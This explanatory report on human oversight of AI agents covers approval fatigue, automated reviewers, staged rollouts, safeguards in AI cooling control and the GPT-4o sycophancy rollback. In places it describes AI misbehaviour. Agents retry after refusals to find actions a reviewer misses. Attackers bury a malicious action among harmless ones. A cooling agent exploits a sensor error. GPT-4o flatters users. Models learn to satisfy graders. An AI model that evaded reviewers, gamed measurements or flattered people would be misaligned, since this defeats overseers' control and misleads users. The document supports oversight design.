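Users approve nearly all requests from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so these rates do not prove that users are careless.

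A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that prompts work badly. But the decline within a session fits what users report about themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and a third of those who answered said they had become less careful about requests over time. About a fifth approved by default.

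*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of developers who closely checked most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who did not, so warnings alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not explain enough, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

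Users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. Monitoring works for mistakes that a user can undo, but not if the agent deletes the only copy of a file before the user interrupts it.

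### Replacing the approver

One response to habitual approval is to ask less often. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced sandboxing, which gives the agent a closed-off area where it can work freely. Companies then began to have a second model make the remaining decisions. Anthropic made this the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and Cursor has done the same for new users.

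Anthropic's classifier resembles the 2017 blocker, but it follows written criteria instead of imitating the user's past decisions. A blocker trained on users who approve 97% of requests would learn to approve almost everything. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. In an earlier check, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

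These systems interrupt people far less. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 of which would have waited for a person under manual approval. The reviewing model denied seven of those, and only three led to a question for the user. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that about 7% of conversations at Cursor had at least one interruption.

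After a refusal, the agent typically receives the reason and tries another route. This lets it keep working, but also lets it search for an action the reviewer will miss, as the Road Runner agent did. Anthropic therefore returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI also stops the agent after repeated refusals. If a company trained its agent on these sessions, it would have to make sure that getting past the reviewer did not count as success.

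### How many questions can one person answer?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions when fresh and 30% when tired. If the agent asks the reviewer to approve every action, the reviewer is tired for nearly the whole day.

The alternative is to ask only about irreversible actions. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, which here means eight questions a day. The table shows the results over 100 days with 100 harmful actions, assuming half of them are irreversible.

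| | Ask about every action | Ask only about irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per day | 1,000 | 8 |
| Share of harmful actions caught when asked | 30% | 80% |
| Irreversible harmful actions that go through | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Reversible harmful actions that go through | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Asking for approval less often prevents 25 more irreversible harms but lets through 15 more reversible ones. This is worthwhile if someone notices the reversible harms and undoes them. The result also depends on sorting the actions correctly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model that sorted tools by their consequences missed 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered. At that error rate, about 16 irreversible harms would go through instead of 10.

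The example assumes that fewer questions keep a reviewer alert, but Yan's main experiment casts doubt on this. People without a software background supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group was asked about only ten actions, because a model had already let safe actions through, and that group blocked 53.9% of the seven. Eighteen questions are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not test the difference between 1,000 questions and eight, but it suggests that a rested reviewer may fall well short of 80%.

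*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who grows less reliable with each request beyond a fixed capacity. The least danger got through when the system referred between 64% and 72% of actions to the reviewer, depending on that capacity. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, not from measurements of real people. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones.

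The shop could not copy the 0.8% rule directly, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible and the refund agent writes to customers all day. A threshold based on cost, such as payments above £100, would keep the number of questions manageable.

### Approving updates instead of actions

A reviewer can also approve changes to the agent. If the shop updates its agent once a week, the reviewer makes only one decision for every 7,000 actions and can be rested when making it. Suppose a bad update would cause one harmful action in every 1,000, or seven a week, all of which the reviewer would prevent by rejecting it. A reviewer who catches 80% of such updates lets through an average of 1.4 harmful actions a week, compared with 4.9 for the tired reviewer who checks every action. If the reviewer catches only 30% of bad updates, the average is also 4.9. A single wrong approval allows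 all seven harmful actions every week until someone finds the problem.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, though many of those rejections may come from preferring another approach rather than spotting a danger.

Updates are hard to judge by reading them, because nobody can read a change to billions of weights, and even a readable change to instructions may have effects that aren't obvious. A manager might approve the line "settle complaints in one message where possible" without foreseeing that the agent will stop asking for photographs. Experienced programmers have the same worry about code. In a survey of 21 coding-agent users in *Hedwig* (2026), the most common concern was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 of them shared. OpenAI found that its automated code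 reviewer caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run the code and look through the whole project. The person approving an update to the refund agent likewise needs to see how the new version handles old conversations. They also need the authority to stop the update, which the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update lacked.

An approved update can also weaken the approval of actions. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines instructions in agents' skill files that loosen or tighten human oversight. If a manager approves an update without noticing a new line that tells the refund agent not to ask before paying, thousands of later refunds go through without approval. A shield in the payment system that enforces the £100 threshold would prevent this.

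## From advice to direct control: Google's data centre cooling

In the first version of Google's system for cooling its data centres, people approved every action. The company later dropped this step because of the work it took. Pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) carry heat away from the servers. Each has a *setpoint*, a target such as a water temperature, for its own controller to reach. Good setpoints are hard to choose because the machines affect one another and the weather keeps changing.

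*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory stage. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained one group of neural networks on old sensor readings to predict energy efficiency. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to screen out recommendations that would break operating limits. In a test at a working data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

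Operators learned practices from the system's advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they told the developers that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself. By August 2018, the system was controlling the equipment directly in several data centres under operators' supervision, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

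### The control loop and its safeguards

Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Its networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and it chooses the combination that should use the least energy within a list of safety limits. It sends that choice from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

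Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The right-hand column gives the main failure that each one addresses.

| Mechanism | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Estimates of uncertainty, with low-confidence actions discarded | Acting on a guess in unfamiliar conditions |
| Two checks of each action, in the cloud and on site | A faulty instruction that one check misses |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | Control based on a lost connection or old readings |
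| Continuous monitoring of the safety limits | Harm that the predictions did not foresee |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | Further harm before a person reacts |
| Smooth transfer during that switch | Sudden changes to the equipment |
| Ordinary rules as a backup | A plant with no controller once the AI is off |
| Human override at any time | Problems that no automatic check recognises |

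The agent produces its own uncertainty estimates, so a bad update could make it wrongly confident. The on-site limits, the backup rules and the override would remain in place after such an update. The computed shields of 2018 would too, but they were derived from a model, whereas operators chose the on-site limits.

### Savings, and the price of caution

When direct control began, the cooling systems were about 12% more efficient than before AI control. Nine months later, the improvement was around 30%, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. One operator was surprised to see the system use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data for the growing savings. But they compare each result with a historical average, so weather or changes to the equipment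 could explain part of the improvement.

Google gave up some energy savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and planned to widen that range as the technology matured. Discarding uncertain actions also limits what the agent can learn, because an agent that never tries an action collects no data that could make it more certain. Gamble and Gao do not estimate how much more energy the system used because of this caution. It can't be inferred from the difference between the 40% saving in 2016 and the 30% saving in 2018, since the first figure comes from a test at one site and the second is an average over several.

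Another Google team, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, did measure what an agent can learn from unfamiliar actions. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, they controlled the fans and water valves on a server floor. They trained one model on a week of records from the ordinary controllers and another on three hours of random changes. For safety, they kept each fan and valve within a range based on past records and limited how much its setting could change in one step. Cooling with the three-hour model cost 3% to 11% less than with the one-week model, depending on the server load and water temperature. The week of records contained less information about the effect of each setting because the ordinary controllers had varied their settings so little. Each model ran for only about a day, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

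### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with the equipment company Trane at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The baseline policy was Trane's rule-based controller.

Each trial lasted three months, and the agent and the baseline controlled the cooling on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. This design makes the result more convincing than Google's comparison with its own past. The agent saved 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial complex, even though engineers had tuned the baseline beforehand. Its savings were smaller in hot weather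 and at high demand, when the machines were close to full capacity and it had fewer choices.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as evidence for reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centres because it found no public primary source confirming that Google used reinforcement learning there. However, Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's.

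Every five minutes, the agent considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each combination, and the agent used the spread of their predictions as its measure of uncertainty. It added this spread to the average prediction before comparing the total with the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and the average prediction is 44.6°F. The agent may use the settings if the spread is 0.3°F, but must discard them if it is 0.5°F.

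The agent treated energy the same way, adding the spread to the predicted use. If it predicted 500 kilowatts with a spread of 10 for one combination of settings, and 490 with a spread of 30 for another, the totals would be 510 and 520, so it would choose the first. In 5% of decisions it subtracted the spread instead, which would give 490 and 460 and favour the second. This amounted to about 14 small experiments a day, all with settings that had already passed the safety checks.

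### Checking a policy that changes every day

Luo and colleagues retrained the networks daily. Early versions learned to predict energy use from the weather and other conditions while ignoring the agent's actions, because the baseline had kept many settings constant. Their predictions on old records still looked accurate. Ten networks with this fault could also make similar predictions, in which case the uncertainty estimate would not have revealed it.

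The team therefore wrote tests from engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at low demand but less at high demand. A test changes the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checks whether the prediction changes as expected. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the test results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team accepted that some changes improved this score but increased the ordinary prediction error.

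A similar test would work for the refund agent. The shop could take an old conversation, remove the photograph of the broken kettle and check that the updated agent becomes less willing to pay. An updated agent that ignored the photograph would fail, even if it matched most of the old decisions.

### Limits that people could not easily write down

The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee that it met the action limits by never proposing a forbidden setting. Meeting the sensor limits depended on predictions, and the agent sometimes broke those limits, at a rate comparable to the baseline's.

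Building managers had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, which left the AI with no permitted action, so the building returned to ordinary control. Others forbade things that the baseline controller did routinely. The team found these limits by comparing the AI's decisions with the baseline's, then worked with Trane's engineers to relax them.

The agent's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for decisions with long-lasting effects. To protect the machines, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the researchers left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules and let the agent control settings that could change more often.

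Sensors also caused trouble, because the agent could learn to depend on their errors. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, where the 45°F limit applied. The agent learned to ask that chiller for 47°F, which produced 45°F at the main thermometer. This saved energy, but if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit until the agent adjusted.

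The agent's choices took effect only after an operator turned on a switch. The system fell back to the baseline if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or proposed no action. Google or Trane could also turn the agent off whenever its choices worried them, and Trane then had to switch it on again by hand. The trials were too short to show how much each safeguard contributed.

### Extending authority one machine at a time

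In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a learning agent in two server rooms at a data centre in China, with 10 and 11 cooling units. The operator first let the agent control four units in each room while ordinary controllers ran the rest. After good results, the operator let it control six, and finally all of them. The energy these units used, relative to the servers' own use, fell by 14% to 21%. The agent ran for over 2,000 hours in 2024 without breaking a safety limit.

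This agent learned entirely from old records, and its designers expected to retrain it every few months, so it did not experiment on working servers. They also averaged its latest five decisions before changing the equipment's settings. If the agent suddenly decided to raise a fan from 50% to 100%, the fan would speed up by ten percentage points at each five-minute step and reach full speed after 20 minutes. That leaves time to notice a mistake but also delays a correct response to a sudden rise in heat.

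*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test environment for liquid cooling, proposes an earlier stage called shadow mode. The agent receives live readings and makes decisions, but the data centre only logs these decisions for comparison with the existing controller's. Operators can then look for bad decisions at no risk, although they cannot see what effects those decisions would have had.

Many operators remain wary of giving AI direct control. Techstrong IT's *Survey* (2026) reports that 52% of data centre operators believe AI improves efficiency, down from 58% a year earlier, and that they trust it much less to control equipment than to predict maintenance needs. Published savings may not persuade them, since Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at another site. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence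 for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the development of algorithms.

### Which of these advantages does a language-model agent have?

Caution worked in these buildings partly because of what the agents controlled. Temperatures usually change over minutes, so an operator or the agent's next decision can often correct a bad setting before it does damage. Sensors measured the quantities that matter for safety, and the old controller could immediately take over the whole plant. One organisation owned the equipment, set the limits and could turn the agent off. Disturbances such as the weather were also not adversarial.

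An agent with access to email, files and payments has these advantages only in part, and they differ from tool to tool.

| | Email | Files | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a mistake | None after sending | Plenty if a backup exists | Some if the payment is held |
| What a program can measure | Recipients and number of messages, but not whether the text misleads | Folders and deletions, but not whether a change is right | Amounts and totals, but not whether the money is owed |
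| Fallback | A person writes the message | An earlier copy | Staff decide |
| Who controls the outcome | Partly the recipient | Usually the owner | Partly the bank and the recipient |

Designers can add some of the missing time by delaying actions. The shop could hold each email for ten minutes and each payment for a day, and move deleted files to a folder that it empties once a month. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the actions while the shop can still cancel them.

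A fallback with enough capacity is harder to provide. If the shop switched off its refund agent, staff would face 10,000 conversations a day. At ten minutes each, this is about 1,700 hours of work, or more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts. The shop would probably have to return to the previous version of the agent, which may share the fault, or accept claims through a simple form and decide them later. A rarely used fallback could also get worse as staff leave or forget the procedures. In the building trials, the old controller ran every other day, so a fault in it would have shown up quickly.

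Delays and fallbacks do not stop customers from adapting to the agent, and an email from a stranger may contain text written to steer the agent. A period without trouble is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a refund agent than for a cooling system. The shop could still give the agent control of one tool at a time, beginning with files the shop backs up, while staff send the emails it drafts and the payments it proposes.

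## Releasing to a few users first: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can release an update to a few users at a time, as well as to a few tools at a time. Software companies have done this for years, calling it a canary release, and companies that run chatbots do it too. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, saw good results, released it to everyone and withdrew it within days.

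### How Netflix runs a canary release

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the method at the streaming company Netflix. Netflix picks a small share of users and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group gets the new version of the software and the other the current one. Both groups use the service at the same time, so a busy evening or a popular film affects them equally. If the group with the new version has clearly more trouble, the new version is the likely cause.

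Engineers want to stop a bad release as early as possible, so they keep checking the results. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check adds another chance of error, as it did for repeated tests on old records. If an engineer applies a 5% test ten times as the data grow, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues had seen Netflix developers test repeatedly in this way, and they warn that the false alarms send people looking for faults that do not exist. They replace the ordinary test with an *anytime-valid test*, whose error rate stays within its set limit however often someone looks at the data.

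They also stopped comparing averages. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a video, and a new version can leave the average unchanged while making a few users wait much longer. The new test therefore requires that, for every possible delay, the new version start at least as large a share of videos within that time as the old version does.

In one canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, the new version started videos more slowly, and the test detected the slowdown in about 65 seconds. The earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more in both cases.

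Showing that a release is harmless takes far more data. Netflix's developers set a tolerance, and the test ends once it has ruled out any difference that large. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a 5% error rate, the method's formula gives a maximum of about 1.3 million observations per version. A streaming service can collect that many quickly, but the shop, with 10,000 conversations a day split between two versions, would need almost nine months.

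### A test that allows constant checking

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) presents a test that requires only error counts. At a large streaming company, the test took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

The shop could use a simplified version. It sends equal numbers of customers to the old and new agents and counts errors, such as failed payments. A score starts at 1. Each error by the new agent multiplies the score by 4/3, and each error by the old agent multiplies it by 2/3. If the score reaches 20, the shop stops the release.

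When both agents are equally good, the next error is equally likely to come from either. The average multiplier is (4/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1 however long the test runs. Because the score is never negative and averages 1, it can reach 20 in at most one case in 20. The test therefore stops at most 5% of harmless updates, even if the shop checks after every error. Lindon and Malek prove that, in general, stopping at 1/u keeps the rate of false alarms at or below u.

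These multipliers suit a new agent that errs twice as often as the old one. Two thirds of all errors then come from the new agent, and the logarithm of the score rises with each error by an average of:

(2/3) × ln(4/3) + (1/3) × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so detection takes about 53 errors on average. The true figure is slightly higher because the last error usually pushes the score past 20.

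If all the errors come from the new agent, 11 are enough to stop the release. But if the new agent's error rate is less than about 41% higher than the old one's, the score tends to fall, and the test may never stop the release. Lindon and Malek's test averages over many possible differences, so it eventually detects any lasting difference. Similar tests can also be used to decide whether an agent keeps an edit to its own instructions.

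### From exposure to harm

The harm from a bad update is roughly a product of three numbers:

expected extra harm = people exposed per day × extra harm per person × days until the old version is back

Suppose the old agent makes an error in 1% of conversations and the new one in 2%. The shop gives the new agent a share of its 10,000 daily conversations, keeps an equal share on the old agent for comparison, and needs one day to roll back after the test stops the release.

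| Share of traffic on the new agent | Time to detection | Extra errors before detection | Extra errors during rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 days | 18 | 1 |
| 5% | 3.5 days | 18 | 5 |
| 50% | 8.5 hours | 18 | 50 |

The number of extra errors before detection does not depend on the size of the canary. The test needs about 53 errors. About 35 of them come from the new agent, and half of those would have happened under the old one too. A smaller canary spreads the same extra errors over more days, although fewer occur during the rollback.

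A small canary release helps much more when the test does not measure the harm. Detection then depends on someone noticing the problem by other means, and the harm done before that is proportional to the number of people exposed.

### The update that users preferred

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. The April update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them to please them. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

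The update came from periodic retraining rather than continuous learning, so users' ratings could affect the model only when OpenAI trained the next version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model on example answers and then used reinforcement learning with a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful.

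The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings make up half of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. If they make up 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66, and the model learns to flatter even though neither signal is broken.

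In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Engineers who approve changes one at a time can therefore miss a fault that appears only when the changes are combined.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the finished model, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran a small *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. Cursor also runs A/B tests on its coding model, Composer. In OpenAI's test, the users who received the new model seemed to like it.

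Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account of the warnings, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss that problem. If they are right, employees had described the problem before launch, and OpenAI lacked only a measurement of it.

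The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Staff monitored the results over the weekend, while users complained publicly about the model's absurd praise. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback.

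Changing the system prompt was quick, but it could not undo the changes that training had made to the weights. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted both versions of the prompt. The first included an instruction to match the user's tone, and the second included one to avoid flattery. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training.

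### Why a larger trial would not have helped

The A/B test measured whether users liked the new model, and they did, so the test's size was not the problem. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in launching the same model. If 55% of users preferred its answers, for example, the margin of error would be about three percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 0.3 with 100,000.

A longer test might have helped if users had grown tired of the flattery. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were also more likely to return each day. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. In a longer test, users would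 probably have kept returning more often to the flattering version, at least for some time.

Netflix did not have this difficulty, because a video that fails to start is a fault whatever the viewer thinks of it, and the software records it automatically. In the GPT-4o case, the fault raised the number OpenAI used to judge success. The shop would have the same problem as OpenAI if it tested its refund agent on customer satisfaction alone.

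A separate test for sycophancy could have caught the problem. Testers can present a chatbot with bad plans or false beliefs and count how often it agrees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that outside experts were astonished that OpenAI did not have one.

A slower rollout could also have reduced the harm, even if no one had detected the problem any sooner. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so limiting the update to 1% of them for a week would have exposed about five million people. The public complaints that led to the rollback came after the full release. Complaints might have built more slowly among five million people, though that is still a large group.

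### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and let some volunteers try certain models before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would explain even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

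The clearest sign of progress came three months later in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that OpenAI scored model answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On fixed test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These A/B tests measured sycophancy directly, which the April test did not.

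The scores still depend on what the grader counts as sycophancy, and a model trained on such scores may learn to satisfy the grader. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a model could learn not to flatter people "when it'll be obvious".

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In 2026, it described deployment simulation, in which it removes the old model's answer from recent conversations and has the new model write another. OpenAI then estimates how often each kind of bad behaviour would occur, and can check the estimate against real traffic after release. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a similar method for comparing chatbots on old prompts.

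*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. In the simulation, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

These reports describe better measurement. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a tester's unease would now be enough to stop a launch.

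### Rare harms and slow ones

A canary can also miss a harm that the company does measure, if the harm is rare. Suppose a harm happens with probability p in each conversation. The chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n conversations without a case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 conversations without a case.

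That is 30 days of the shop's full traffic, or more than eight years of traffic to a 1% canary. Deployment simulation makes trials easier to run but has the same kind of limit. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the lowest rate it can measure is one case in 200,000 messages.

Comparing two versions is somewhat easier than proving that one is safe, but it can still be slow. The refund update in the earlier example raised fraudulent payments from 2 to 10 in every 10,000 conversations. With the score described above, the shop would need to see about 17 fraudulent payments to detect the change. If each version handled 1% of traffic, this would take almost five months.

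The same arithmetic applies to vulnerable users of a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot had harmed. A test group of 10,000 would include about seven people with such signs. If an update doubled that number to 14, the company could not be confident that the update was responsible, because an increase that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

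Other harms are common enough but appear late. Some ChatGPT users in the New York Times report were caught up in delusional conversations for weeks or months, so a test lasting a few days could not have measured the outcome. If the shop learns of fraud 30 days after a payment and completes its rollout after two weeks, all customers will have used the new agent for 16 days before the first report arrives. The shop can keep a small group on the old agent for several months after the release to compare the two when late reports come in. This helps the shop recognise the harm but does not prevent it.

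### Retrain, raise an alert or roll back

Performance can fall because the latest update was bad, but also because the world has changed or the incoming data is faulty. If the world has changed, the old version could perform even worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of rules called RAR for choosing a response.

RAR retrains a model only if a detector has found a change, the correct answers are known for at least 70% of the training window, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but any of these conditions is not met, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model. This prevents the model from learning from a few doubtful records.

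Each retrained model then goes through a canary with two stages. It first handles 20% of cases, and then all of them while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system rolls back if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or is receiving corrupted data. Before replacing the old model for good, it must also pass a test on the cases where exactly one of the two models was right:

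z = (cases only the new model got right − cases only the old model got right) / √(all such cases)

By default, the new model needs a z of at least 1 to stay. If it wins 60 such cases and the old one wins 40, z is 2 and the new model stays. If the result is 52 to 48, z is 0.4 and the system restores the old model. The system counts only cases with known answers, so the trial takes longer when the answers arrive late.

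Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 streams of tabular data, such as electricity prices and flight records. When a retraining was penalised no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved overall results on 11 of the streams. The canary had rejected many retrained models that would have made better predictions. Simple retraining also did better than RAR on a stream with subtly corrupted data, which should have suited RAR, even though the rollbacks took place. On four streams, RAR beat constant retraining, retraining after every detected change, and never retraining, but only when a retraining was penalised at least 40 to 240 times as heavily as an error.

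These experiments counted every wrong prediction equally, so preventing a serious mistake counted no more than preventing a minor one. A canary might still be worthwhile for the shop, which counts a payment to a fraudster as 50 times worse than an unsettled complaint. But the results show that a canary can do harm by keeping an outdated model in service.

Sadeghian and colleagues also found that a more precise canary does not always lead to better decisions. One way of assigning cases made the accuracy estimate 2.3 times as precise, but it did not improve the overall result on the electricity data. A short trial may accurately measure performance during the trial and still predict later performance poorly. RAR would also have missed the GPT-4o fault if it had used thumbs-up ratings as its measure of a correct answer.

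### What rollback cannot undo

The version restored by a rollback may have faults of its own. The one that OpenAI restored in April 2025 dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in areas such as credit and healthcare, an automatic rollback can silently restore a model that engineers had retrained because of known faults.

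Rollback also doesn't undo what has already happened to people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot be attributed specifically to the withdrawn update, which was available for only a few days, but they show how serious the effects of a chatbot's behaviour can be. The shop has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It can restore the old refund agent in a day, but it may never recover money from a fraudster or win back a customer whose valid claim the new agent refused.

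Some effects of an update can also remain in the system after the old weights are restored. An agent that stores memories of its conversations will still have them. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Users' ratings remain too. If the shop trained its next agent on ratings collected while a faulty one was paying every claim, it would reward the same behaviour again. To avoid this, the shop needs to record which version produced each conversation and leave the faulty version's conversations out of the training data.

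## Retraining on live users every few hours: Cursor's Tab and Composer

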